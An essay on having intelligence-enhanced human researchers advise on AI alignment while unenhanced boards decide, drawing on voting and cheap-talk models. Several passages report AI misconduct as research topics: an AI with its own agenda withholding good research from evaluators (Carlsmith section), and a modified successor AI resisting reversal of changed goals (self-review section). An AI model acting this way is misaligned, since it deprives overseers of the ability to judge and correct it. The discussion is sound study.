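# Enhanced researchers as advisers, with unenhanced people deciding

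## What is the arrangement, and why would anyone want it?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want, and that keep doing so as they become more capable. The problem is hardest for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the smartest humans at nearly every kind of thinking, because people might be unable to correct a serious mistake. Some researchers doubt that people of present-day ability can solve this version of the problem. They propose raising human intelligence first and then giving the problem to the smarter researchers who result.

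Raising people's intelligence might also change what they care about, and one safeguard is to let them advise but not decide. The enhanced advisers are researchers whose intelligence some intervention has raised well beyond the present human range. The deciders are unenhanced people or bodies, such as a committee, an agency or a board, who can accept or reject the advisers' recommendations. No recommendation goes ahead without ratification, the deciders' formal approval. Before ratifying a proposal, the deciders could pass it to a red team, a group whose job is to find faults in it.

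Drug regulators already work somewhat like this, taking advice from expert committees but making the decisions themselves. However, many of a regulator's own staff could have sat on those committees, whereas unenhanced deciders would need enhanced advisers because they could not do the advisers' job themselves.

Supporters of this arrangement have to believe that unenhanced people are unlikely to solve alignment by themselves, since otherwise enhancement would be unnecessary. They also have to believe that enhanced people might not deserve to make the final decisions. If they did, requiring unenhanced people to approve their advice would only add delay and the errors of less able judges.

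### What strong enhancement would involve

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, proposes a target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024): many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. That is a nominal IQ of 205 on the usual scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived, so the target is an ambition rather than a level any test can measure. He aims this high because he thinks that getting safely through the creation of human-level AI probably requires solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. He stops at seven because each further step adds risk.

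He goes through several routes:

- Germline engineering means making a child from a cell whose genome carries many variants that go with high intelligence, either by editing stem cells or by repeated selection among cells in the laboratory. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is the route that will work. The main unsolved step is epigenetic: the cell's DNA needs the right pattern of chemical marks for an embryo to develop normally, and nobody fully knows how to produce it. The child then has to grow up.
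- Gene editing in adults would put the same variants into living brain cells. Delivery is difficult, the editing tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have finished their work by adulthood. He puts an optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations.
- Electrical interfaces would link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. He guesses that a large effect within one brain needs more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.
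- Neural transplantation would add more than a hundred million lab-grown neurons. The surgery is risky, nobody can yet grow neurons of good enough quality, and the limit on thinking may lie in the brain's long-range wiring anyway.
- Brain emulation would scan a brain, run it as software and then improve the software. Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons well enough to do it, and a partial success could itself be a dangerous advance in AI.

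For the germline route, he bases his estimate on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Existing scores for IQ explain over 12% of the variance between people, which means a correlation of at least one third between score and trait. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise the trait by about 3.3, or 50 IQ points. Reaching seven standard deviations from an average starting point would require raising the score by about twenty, or using a much more predictive score. No one knows whether this relationship holds that far outside the range of living people.

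The technology now on sale is nowhere near this. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, ranks a couple's IVF embryos on traits that include predicted intelligence. A fertility doctor who offers the service stressed to CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, that it screens embryos and doesn't change their genes. The company advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that this is the predicted gap between the top and bottom of ten hypothetical embryos, not a gain that any child can count on. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the best of ten would be about 7 points above an average embryo on the company's figures, and cites a 2019 estimate in the journal *Cell* of about 3 points.

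A rough calculation reproduces the company's number and shows why selecting from more embryos would not be enough. IQ varies among full siblings with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. Nucleus claims that its score captures 19% of that variance, which would give predictions with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The highest and lowest of ten random draws differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, or 14 points. But the best of a thousand embryos would beat the average by only about 15 points, and the target is a gain of 105. Proponents therefore put their hopes in editing or many rounds of selection.

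Even the modest claim is disputed. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could pick out the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not yet use such screening. Embryo editing is less advanced. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American firms, Origin Genomics and Preventive, whose work on it is at a very early stage. Origin is targeting inherited diseases, not intelligence, and US law forbids making babies from edited embryos.

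So no enhanced advisers exist, and no method now in use could produce one.

### The case for enhanced researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a halt to frontier AI development because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Enhancement is their leading suggestion for what to do with the time a halt would buy. The companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*

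They worry more about misplaced confidence than about a lack of cleverness. Alignment seems solvable to them in principle, but they think humans are not capable enough for believing they have a solution to be good evidence of having one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. In most sciences such mistakes do little harm because experiments eventually correct them, but with superintelligence the correcting experiment could be fatal. They therefore want people who can get hard theoretical questions right before the evidence is conclusive, as Einstein did with general relativity on rather thin evidence. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might come to expect success only where they would in fact succeed.

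This is roughly Benson-Tilsen's target. If ability follows a bell curve, the ablest of eight billion people are a little over six standard deviations above the mean, so seven is somewhat beyond them. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, he gives a reason to think extra intelligence would favour safety. People who only want to build powerful AI can make many attempts and learn from each failure, but people who need the first such system to be safe get one attempt and have to rely on theory, so more thinking power should help them more. In a sequel he gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. Work on making AI more capable has many experiments and splits easily among many people, while alignment work has few informative experiments and has to be done more nearly in sequence. Both considerations are plausible, and nobody has a way to weigh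 them against each other.

MIRI's case for trusting enhanced researchers is that humans come "pre-aligned". A modestly smarter person would still have a human brain with human emotions, and the smartest people alive have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. A second page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people can usually follow one another's reasoning and seem to have some chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones, though it claims no guarantee.

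Yudkowsky and Soares concede what they call a weak human alignment problem. Any group has conflicts of interest and bad incentives, and these matter far more when the group's task is to create superintelligence. The site calls fear of a power grab entirely reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They do not describe that institution on the site, but one candidate would be an arrangement in which enhanced advisers make recommendations and unenhanced people ratify them.

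The first two conditions are much easier to meet when enhancing adults than when enhancing embryos. One can pick a visibly altruistic adult, enhance her a little, and check whether she is still the same person before going further. But adult gene editing could add at most two or three standard deviations, even on optimistic assumptions, and the method Benson-Tilsen expects to work begins before birth, when nobody can yet observe altruism. Institutions would instead have to test for altruism when hiring these people as adults, and the candidates may be much smarter than their interviewers. Enhancing people "slowly" would mean making small steps from one cohort of children to the next, which would take decades.

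### Value drift

Value drift is a change in what a person ultimately cares about that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. It would be drift if a charity donor stopped caring whether anyone gets help, but not if the donor learned that the charity was a fraud and gave to another one, since the donor would still want to help. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value drift threat models* says that drift occurs when something other than the endorsement of a person's current values determines how those values extend to strange situations. The examples there include people who modify their own cognition, though the contributor thinks that a rapid and permanent change of surroundings is enough.

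Benson-Tilsen rates the danger much higher for brain emulation than for any other method. The structures beneath the cortex carry much of what a person values, and their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so they take more scientific work to model accurately. A team under pressure to get an emulation running would copy what it could and fill in the rest with whatever seemed to work. The result might reason well but want slightly (or very) different things from the person whose brain was copied. He worries less about the other methods because they start with a working human brain and alter it. This is an informed judgment about mechanisms, as nobody has measured drift in values under any of these methods.

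The word fits germline engineering less well, because there is no earlier self whose endorsement could be the standard. One can instead fear that such children will grow up with values their society would not endorse. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects every argument he can find that enhancement would make AI more dangerous, makes this a main theme. Very intelligent people would fall outside the range of people a society has learned to raise. It would be worse at passing on its ethics to them, giving them peers and support, and noticing when they were mistaken, overconfident or lying. Enhancement aimed at IQ might also give people more capability without more wisdom, and he asks the reader to imagine a three-year-old with an adult's strength and a toddler's self-control. Early users of the technology might be people who generally ignore reasons for caution, and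 they might raise their children accordingly.

He says he does not believe everything on this list, but he still thinks enhancement is worth pursuing. However, he assumes that restricting enhancement to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught, which conflicts with MIRI's conditions. If he is right, altruism has to be secured by choosing the right advisers from among many enhanced people, rather than by choosing whom to enhance. A commenter on his later post, *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, suggests subsidising cognitive enhancement for people who also volunteer for moral enhancement, but admits that it is hard to say who would define moral improvement.

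The claim that humans come pre-aligned rests on experience with people inside the present range of intelligence. It seems broadly right there, since high intelligence does not turn people into monsters. Advisers at seven standard deviations above the mean would be outside that range by design. Nobody could rule out in advance that their values would go wrong, though being outside the range is not evidence that they would. If the method of enhancement were the cause, every adviser who had undergone it might have drifted the same way. These possibilities are enough to justify keeping unenhanced people as the deciders.

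### Why checking the finished work is not enough

An obvious reply is that advisers' motives hardly matter if deciders can check the work, since a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. If deciders judged each result on its merits, advisers with odd values could do no harm, and the arrangement would be easy to run.

The reply holds for only some research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He is writing about research done by AI systems, but his categories also apply to enhanced researchers because they depend on what checks are available, not on who did the work. In what he calls "number go up" domains, progress can be measured clearly, for example by a fall in a model's error rate. In normal science, where he includes mathematics, the questions are fuzzier (was this a good experiment, does the explanation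 fit the data?), but experiments and mathematics keep opinion in check, and experts have a strong record of agreement. The rest is conceptual research, which neither experiment nor formal proof can check by the time someone has to rely on it, so people can assess it only by thinking and arguing about it. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last and progress is harder to see.

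Much alignment work is conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith lists threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe), attempts to formalise what an agent is, overall strategies, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Two tasks that one would especially want enhanced advisers to do are also conceptual.

One is the choice of research directions. If people spend ten years on one approach and drop another, they can see the consequences only after the ten years, and they have no results from the dropped approach for comparison. The other is the judgment that a theory is sound. Software can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what matters about a real superintelligence. Experiments on weaker systems help confirm this only if those systems resemble the stronger one in the relevant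 respects, and people have to reason about whether they do.

Einstein is an awkward model for MIRI's purpose. Carlsmith also uses him, as an example of research that is not conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but far less gifted physicists could confirm it by testing its predictions and checking its mathematics. The equivalent test for a theory of how to align superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence, and the deciders would have to make their decision before seeing the result.

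When work is hard to assess, people fall back on assessing its source. Carlsmith calls assessing the work output-focused evaluation and assessing the source process-focused evaluation, and observes that most real judgments mix the two. A detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that he could invent it. If he were far cleverer than she supposed, the story would be weaker evidence. The deciders would be in her position with an enhanced adviser. Unlike people who evaluate an AI system, they would know the adviser as a fellow human with a history and a reputation, but they couldn't run the adviser through thousands of varied test situations and compare the results. Process-focused evaluation relies on the assumption that a colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, and value drift undermines that assumption.

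People who check finished work also can't assess work they never receive. Carlsmith notes that an AI system with its own agenda might withhold good research even from people who would recognise its value. An adviser could do the same by leaving a promising direction off the list, or by losing interest in it for reasons that sound sensible.

How much this matters depends on how much of alignment work is conceptual, and people in the field disagree about that. Carlsmith reports that some consider conceptual research almost all that matters and others consider it nearly irrelevant. He assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence needs a lot of it, but is cautiously optimistic that experimental work, which people can evaluate reasonably well, would get the field as far as AI researchers as good as the best human ones. He also thinks that human reflection gives some signal on conceptual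 questions, and that philosophers agree on the quality of an argument more often than on its conclusion. Deciders who insisted on checkable results would still get a great deal on his view, but little of what they needed on MIRI's, which is that the field lacks sound theoretical judgment on a problem that allows no second try. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 list complicates both views, because alignment work seems to depend on wisdom, humility and taste more than ordinary technical work does, and those traits are less closely tied to IQ. The advisers' advantage might then be smallest in the work that is hardest to check.

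Suppose the advisers submit a theory of how to build a superintelligence that accepts human correction. Proof-checking software confirms all forty of its theorems, and small trial systems behave as it predicts. The advisers also recommend closing two rival research programmes, arguing that both are dead ends. The deciders can be sure of the theorems and fairly sure of the trials. But they must also judge whether the theory's assumptions hold for a system far more capable than the trial ones, and whether the rival programmes really are dead ends. On both questions they would have to take the advisers' word or rely on their own thinking, and enhancement was proposed because that thinking was inadequate.

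Unenhanced people who act only on advice they can check will get useful mathematics and engineering, but they will give up the judgment that people were enhanced to provide. To act on that judgment as well, they need some way to check it other than working it out again themselves.

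## What exactly would the unenhanced people decide?

In a hypothetical case, twenty enhanced researchers advise a project that intends to build its first powerful AI. They have compared several ways to make such a system safe and recommend approach A to a board of nine unenhanced members. No experiment can show beforehand that A is sound. The project may not build anything without five votes from the board.

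The board has formal authority, meaning the right to decide, but the rules for its decisions affect how much it controls, even if every member understands the subject perfectly and no adviser lies. The advisers might bring it one finished plan to accept or reject. Or the board might choose among several plans, change them, and settle in advance what happens if it likes none of them.

### The agenda-setter model

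Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They modelled American communities where officials propose a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If residents vote no, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Nobody else can make a proposal, so voters have to compare the officials' offer with the fallback rather than with the budget they would like best. Economists had often assumed that competition between proposals would bring spending to the level the middle voter wanted, but these communities have no such competition.

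To apply the model to the board with invented numbers, suppose the project can build its AI at different scales, from 0 (building nothing) to 10 (building the most capable version at once). The advisers want 10. The board wants 3, a much weaker system under tight restrictions, and it likes an option less the further it is from 3 in either direction. If the nine members disagree, 3 is what the middle member wants, since that member's vote decides the outcome. If the board refuses, the outcome is 0.

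The board's ideal is 3, which is equally far from 0 and 6, so the board has no reason to refuse if the advisers propose 6. In the model, the board accepts a tie, and the advisers could avoid the tie by offering 5.9. The project goes ahead at twice the scale the board wanted, and the board is no better off than if the advisers had proposed nothing.

This doesn't require bad motives. Romer and Rosenthal's typical agenda setter is a professional, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more of the service would be good for the community. Advisers could do the same even if their values had not drifted at all.

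Other rules give other outcomes:

| Rule | Outcome | Distance from what the board wants |
|---|---|---|
| One offer, and refusal leads to 0 | 6 | 3 |
| One offer, and refusal leads to 2 | 4 | 1 |
| One offer, and refusal leads to −4 | 10 | 7 |
| The board may amend the offer | 3 | 0 |
| The board may pick anything from 0 to 10 | 3 | 0 |
| The advisers write the menu, knowing that the board wants 3 | 6 | 3 |

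A fallback of −4 stands for something worse than building nothing, such as a reckless competitor building a powerful AI first.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know what each option would lead to. The board wouldn't know this about approach A, and an option that the advisers described as a 3 might actually be a 9. So the model covers only the part of the problem that good procedure can fix.

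### Who sets the agenda, and how many options the board sees

Whoever sets the agenda chooses which questions reach the board and in what order. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports early research suggesting that, in some circumstances, someone who controls only the agenda can control a group's decision. Researchers did not know at the time how wide that range of circumstances was.

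A standard voting puzzle shows how the order of votes can matter. Suppose three board members rank the approaches A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. In votes between two approaches, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six to three. Advisers who want A can get it by asking the board to choose between B and C first, because B wins that vote and then loses to A. They could get B or C instead by changing the order, without persuading anyone. The board could protect itself by having every member write down a full ranking before any vote, which would reveal the cycle.

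Asking for a menu of options helps less than one might expect if the advisers write it. Advisers who know that the board wants 3 can offer 6, 8 and 10, and the board will pick 6. Advisers who are unsure what the board wants behave differently. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer with this uncertainty and finds that, under reasonable conditions, the proposer does best by letting the other side choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. This removes most of the advantage of making the proposal.

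Suppose the advisers think there is a 40% chance that the board wants 3 and a 60% chance that it wants 7. With a single offer, their best average outcome is 6, whether they propose 6, which always passes, or 10, which passes only if the board wants 7. If they offer a choice between 4 and 10, the average rises to 7.6, because a board that wants 3 takes the 4 and a board that wants 7 finds 10 no worse than 4. The advisers offer this choice out of self-interest, but it also gives a board that wants 3 an option much closer to what it wants.

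The protection depends on the advisers not knowing the board's preferences, and enhanced people might become very good at predicting what nine colleagues want. The board could keep its preferences to itself, but then the advisers couldn't direct their research towards what it wants. Kartik and his co-authors also find that the proposer offers less choice when he expects the other side to agree with him, so a board with a reputation for being friendly should expect fewer options. It seems better for the board to specify some of the options itself, for example by requiring that they always include a small trial and a delay.

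### Whether the board may amend

With a right of amendment, the board could turn the 6 into a 3, but it may not know how to write a good amendment. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions even if it wanted to obey. The gap between the board and its advisers is far smaller, since both are human, but a member who cut one component of approach A to save money might still ruin the rest. The board could more safely amend the conditions around A: how large the trial is, who may use the system, what evidence the next stage requires, and whether work on B continues.

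There is also a case against letting the board amend at all. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) explain why the US House of Representatives so often gives up its right to amend bills from its own expert committees. In their model, a committee that expects the full House to rewrite its bill has less reason to study the subject. It also has reason to be vague, because the House could use precise information to choose a policy the committee dislikes. Barring amendments gives the committee more influence, and in return the House gets better information. The House gains on balance unless the committee's preferences are extremely far from its own or expertise is too hard to acquire.

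Enhanced advisers would likewise be tempted to be vague. But the House has a fair idea of what its committee members want, whereas the board exists because nobody can be sure how much the advisers' values have changed. If they have changed a lot, Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument no longer supports barring amendments.

The board might not have to decide in advance whether to allow amendments. In the model in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999), the majority decides this only after it has seen the committee's bill. When policies differ in more than one respect, the majority almost always bars amendments, yet the result can be arbitrarily close to what free amendment would have produced. Presumably the committee moderates its bill because the majority could allow amendments. That would suit a board that is bad at drafting, though the board would still have to recognise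 an immoderate proposal.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sketches an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome before the programmers irrevocably started the AI, and to return a single bit, yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote, because he worried that reviewers who could adjust the outcome might do so to suit themselves. He would tolerate about three attempts, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence, since a choice among three options carries log₂ 3 bits.

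By this measure, a board with unlimited refusals can steer the outcome, since it can keep rejecting offers until one reaches 3. Yudkowsky's rule makes sense if the thing under review is supposed to express everyone's wishes and the reviewer is the more likely source of bias. In the board's case, the advisers are the suspected source, which is a reason to give the board more than one bit.

### What happens if the board refuses

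The fallback is easy to overlook because it is written in the rules rather than in the proposal. In the example, for each step the fallback gets worse, the advisers can move their offer one step further from what the board wants, until the offer reaches 10.

Romer and Rosenthal drew some odd-looking conclusions from this. In Oregon, a school district's fallback budget depended on a tax base from 1916, and in many districts it was zero. They predicted that districts with a low base would end up spending more, because the alternative to the proposed budget was no money for schools. They also argued that voters could be better off if officials could levy some tax without asking them. They warned that "zero-base" budgeting, in which an agency has to justify its whole budget from scratch, might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to discipline, at least where the legislature would never let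 the budget go to zero.

A rule that closes the project if the board votes no would give the advisers more power over any board that valued the project, even though it sounds like a strict safeguard. The board would do better with a fallback it found acceptable, such as continued small-scale research on both A and B, funded by money it had already approved.

The project's rules can't determine everything that happens after a refusal. Yudkowsky wrote that until the last irrevocable step one can always say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. That is true if nobody else is about to build a dangerous AI. Under an enforced international halt, refusal might really be worth 0, but in a race it could be worth −4. Besides giving the board more time to think, the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would therefore put it in a stronger position to refuse its own advisers.

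Advisers who can keep making new proposals can also get around a good fallback. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, fitting each one to what earlier votes have left in place. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters understand what she is doing. The result requires a rich range of possible policies, which a board would have if it voted on scale, budget, timing and secrecy together. It also depends on majority voting, because different majorities can pass different proposals, while a single decider could refuse every change for the worse. A nine-member board might therefore want a rule that its decisions stand for a year or two.

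### Which decisions need approval

If the board had to approve every research choice, and each of the twenty advisers made five choices a week about what to try next, the board would spend fifty hours a week in meetings at half an hour per choice. Its members would start approving proposals without reading them, or the research would slow down while advisers waited for approval.

Requiring approval only for irreversible steps, such as switching on a powerful system, takes much less work, but many smaller choices can settle the matter before the board votes. If the advisers stop work on B in the second year and present A in the sixth, the board can still ask for B, but it would have to wait four years for B to catch up. Each choice was reversible when the advisers made it, but together the choices left the board with a worse alternative to A.

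A reasonable middle course is to require the unenhanced people's approval for any step that would take more than, say, a year to undo. That would include closing a major line of research, publishing a method that others could misuse, and building or releasing a system. Someone would have to judge how long each step would take to undo, and the advisers will usually be best able to do that.

### Who sits on the board

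Elected officials or their appointees can answer to the public and lose their jobs, but most would depend heavily on the advisers to understand the question. Unenhanced scientists could follow more of the argument, but they might share the advisers' assumptions or badly want the project to succeed.

A jury drawn at random would represent the people who have to live with the result. If the organisers draw the jurors only after the advisers have submitted their options, the advisers can't tailor those options to nine known people, which might be an advantage, going by Kartik and his co-authors' model. However, the jurors would have the least chance of spotting a technical fault.

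A red team seems better suited to helping the deciders than to deciding. Its members will find faults in any proposal, so if they held the votes, they might never approve anything. They could instead report to the board and have the right to see the advisers' working and propose an option of their own.

Temperament matters too. Yudkowsky wanted his Last Judge to be tolerant and broad-minded because he expected even a very good future to shock people of the present. He asks the reader to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and if they had held a veto, they would have blocked a moral improvement. The nine members could likewise mistake an adviser's moral progress for value drift. They would also have less information than the Last Judge, because they would see only a proposal and the arguments for it, while the Last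 Judge was to see the predicted outcome itself.

### The same recommendation before two boards

Suppose the board votes only once, on the final construction. The advisers dropped approach B in the second year without asking anyone. In the sixth year they propose building the full-scale system with approach A. The board can't amend the plan, and rejecting it would close the project while a competitor carries on. Three members would have preferred a small trial and two wanted to see B developed, but they can't vote for either. All five think the plan is better than closing the project, so it passes by nine votes to none, even though a majority of the board wanted something else.

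Now suppose the board must approve the closure of any major research programme. In the second year it hears the advisers' case against B and a red team's reply, and it keeps a small group working on B. In the sixth year it requires at least three options and is given A at full scale, A in a small trial, and two more years of work on both approaches. If the board rejects them all, both programmes continue on their existing budgets. It chooses the small trial and requires another vote before any expansion.

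In this version, the board gets much closer to what its members want. But it has also paid for four years of work on B, which the advisers may have been right to call a dead end, and it has delayed a system that may have been safe. It still doesn't know whether A is sound. If A fails only in highly capable systems, the small trial will succeed, and the board will be more confident at the next vote than it should be.

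### Review by an earlier self

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay about raising intelligence through brain-computer interfaces, suggests that the reviewer could be the person's earlier self instead of someone else. A mind that modifies itself would leave behind its previous version, which could examine the new one and reverse the change. This suits the problem of value drift unusually well, because the earlier self is the one who can say what the person would have endorsed.

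The commenter adds that the scheme works much better if the modified mind stays honest with its evaluator about what it has become. The commenter also suggests monitors at several levels. A much older version could pass its judgments to an intermediate one that better understands the newest, and the versions could vote. The commenter says some version of the mind must also be able to revise the whole structure, or the structure will eventually become a broken formality.

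That last condition is hard to reconcile with using the scheme as a safeguard. An enhanced version that can rewrite the rules of review can also remove the review. But if only the earlier version can rewrite them, the rules may stop making sense as the gap between the two versions grows. Layers keep each gap small, but an earlier self that accepts a slight change in values may hand the next review to someone who will accept a little more change.

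The modified mind might also resist being changed back. In the discussion of petersalib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which concerns AI systems, one objection to such schemes is that a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals. Someone other than the successor would therefore have to hold the power to reverse a change, or the successor would have to keep a promise to submit to reversal. The commenter on the enhancement essay expects many successes, perhaps most, to depend on an enhanced mind keeping a promise or commitment. The essay is more optimistic about drift, on the grounds that smarter people with better insight into their own minds could hold their values steadier, but it offers no measurements.

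The idea suits software best, because one can copy a program before changing it. The commenter is thinking partly of uploaded minds, and notes that reversing a change might mean terminating the changed version. If that version is a person, terminating it would be killing someone, and an earlier self might understandably refuse to do it.

After an adult is enhanced, no unenhanced version of her remains to consult. If doctors could switch off her implant, she might review her enhanced decisions in her ordinary state, provided that the implant had not already changed the brain around it. Gene editing has no such switch, and someone enhanced as an embryo never had an unenhanced self. The nearest substitute would be an earlier, less enhanced generation of advisers. They could follow more of the reasoning than the board could, but they would be different people with their own values.

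## How much of the advisers' value survives when someone else decides?

A board with good rules for amending and refusing proposals still depends on its advisers to learn which proposal is right. If the advisers' goals differ slightly from the board's, they have a reason to slant their advice, and a board that knows this has a reason to discount it. The board then decides without some of what the advisers know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem between an adviser who knows the facts and a decider who doesn't.

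### Why biased advisers have to be vague

Suppose the board must choose the scale of its first AI system, from 0 to 1. The advisers know the right scale, meaning the one the board would choose if it knew everything they know. The board knows only that every scale is equally likely to be right. Its loss is the square of the distance between the scale it picks and the right one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The advisers want the system to be larger than the right scale by a fixed amount b, their bias, and their loss is the squared distance from that larger scale. They can say anything without penalty, and the board can't check it, a situation economists call cheap talk.

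Exact reports can't work here. Suppose b is 0.1. If the board believed every number it heard, advisers who knew the right number was 0.5 would say 0.6. The board would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the advisers would say 0.7, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

A vaguer report can work. In a 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor derives the simplest case, in which the adviser says only "low" or "high". With b at 0.1, "low" has to mean below 0.3 and "high" above it. The board responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. Advisers who know that the right scale is exactly 0.3 want 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so they don't care which word they use. If the right scale is 0.25, they want 0.35. They would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would get them 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so they truthfully say "low".

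The same reasoning gives the size of every range. Where two ranges meet, the advisers' target must lie halfway between their midpoints, which requires the upper range to be wider than the lower one by 4b. With b at 0.05, three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A larger bias makes the widths grow faster, so fewer ranges fit. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range fits and the board learns nothing. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

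The ranges are narrowest at the bottom, so the board learns most when the advisers recommend something small. People reason the same way when they trust a salesman who tells them not to buy. But this reasoning helps only if the board knows which way its advisers lean, and advisers whose values have changed could lean in any direction.

These are also the best cases. Crawford and Sobel's model always allows a worse outcome, in which the board ignores its advisers, so they have no reason to say anything informative, and the board is then right to ignore them. A board could therefore lose good advice by expecting it to be worthless.

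### What the board pays for keeping the decision

Without advice, the board should choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. That loss is the full value of the advisers' knowledge, because a board that knew everything they know would lose nothing. If the board hands over the decision, the advisers always choose a scale that is too large by b, and the board loses b². If the board decides after the advisers name one of n ranges, its average loss is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. The table uses the largest number of ranges that each bias allows.

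| Bias b | Ranges | Loss with advice | Value kept | Loss if advisers decide | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% | 0.0001 | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% | 0.0025 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% | 0.01 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% | 0.04 | 52% |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0% | 0.073 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0% | 0.09 | less than nothing |

Handing over the decision is better than taking advice in every row but the last. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that a decider should prefer to delegate as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In this example, that holds whenever advice gives the board any information. With two ranges, the loss is b² plus 1/48 from taking advice and b² from handing over, and adding more ranges doesn't change the ranking. Handing over remains better than deciding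 alone until b reaches about 0.29.

For small biases, the loss from advice is roughly b/3. Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. The vagueness hurts the advisers too. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) points out that the adviser's average loss equals the decider's plus b², so both would gain if the adviser could commit to being precise.

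More elaborate ways of communicating recover only a little of the lost value. With b at 0.1, Blume and colleagues reduce the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300 by adding a small chance that a message gets garbled. This makes the board's response to the lowest message less extreme, and so closer to what the advisers want. They also report that a decider who commits in advance to an arbitrator's decision does strictly better than one who only listens. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares these procedures in detail.

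Real people may be more honest than simple theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory game in which a manager chooses one of three projects, and only a worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three situations they want the same project, and in the fourth they want opposite ones. The workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. Overall, their messages were more informative than the simplest theory predicts. One reason may be that some people dislike lying, and Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models advisers who incur a penalty when they lie.

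This is only partly reassuring for the board. Its advisers might be honest about nearly everything and still mislead it on the few questions where their values had changed, and the board kept the power to decide because of those questions.

### Keeping only a veto

The board could let the advisers choose and keep only a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decider worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because advisers who fear refusal propose what will pass instead of what they think is best.

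*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) reaches the opposite conclusion in a different model, where the veto leads the adviser to drop poor projects that he would otherwise have carried out. If such projects are likely enough, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) describes work by Mylovanov showing that a veto can produce the best possible outcome for the decider if she carefully chooses what happens after a refusal.

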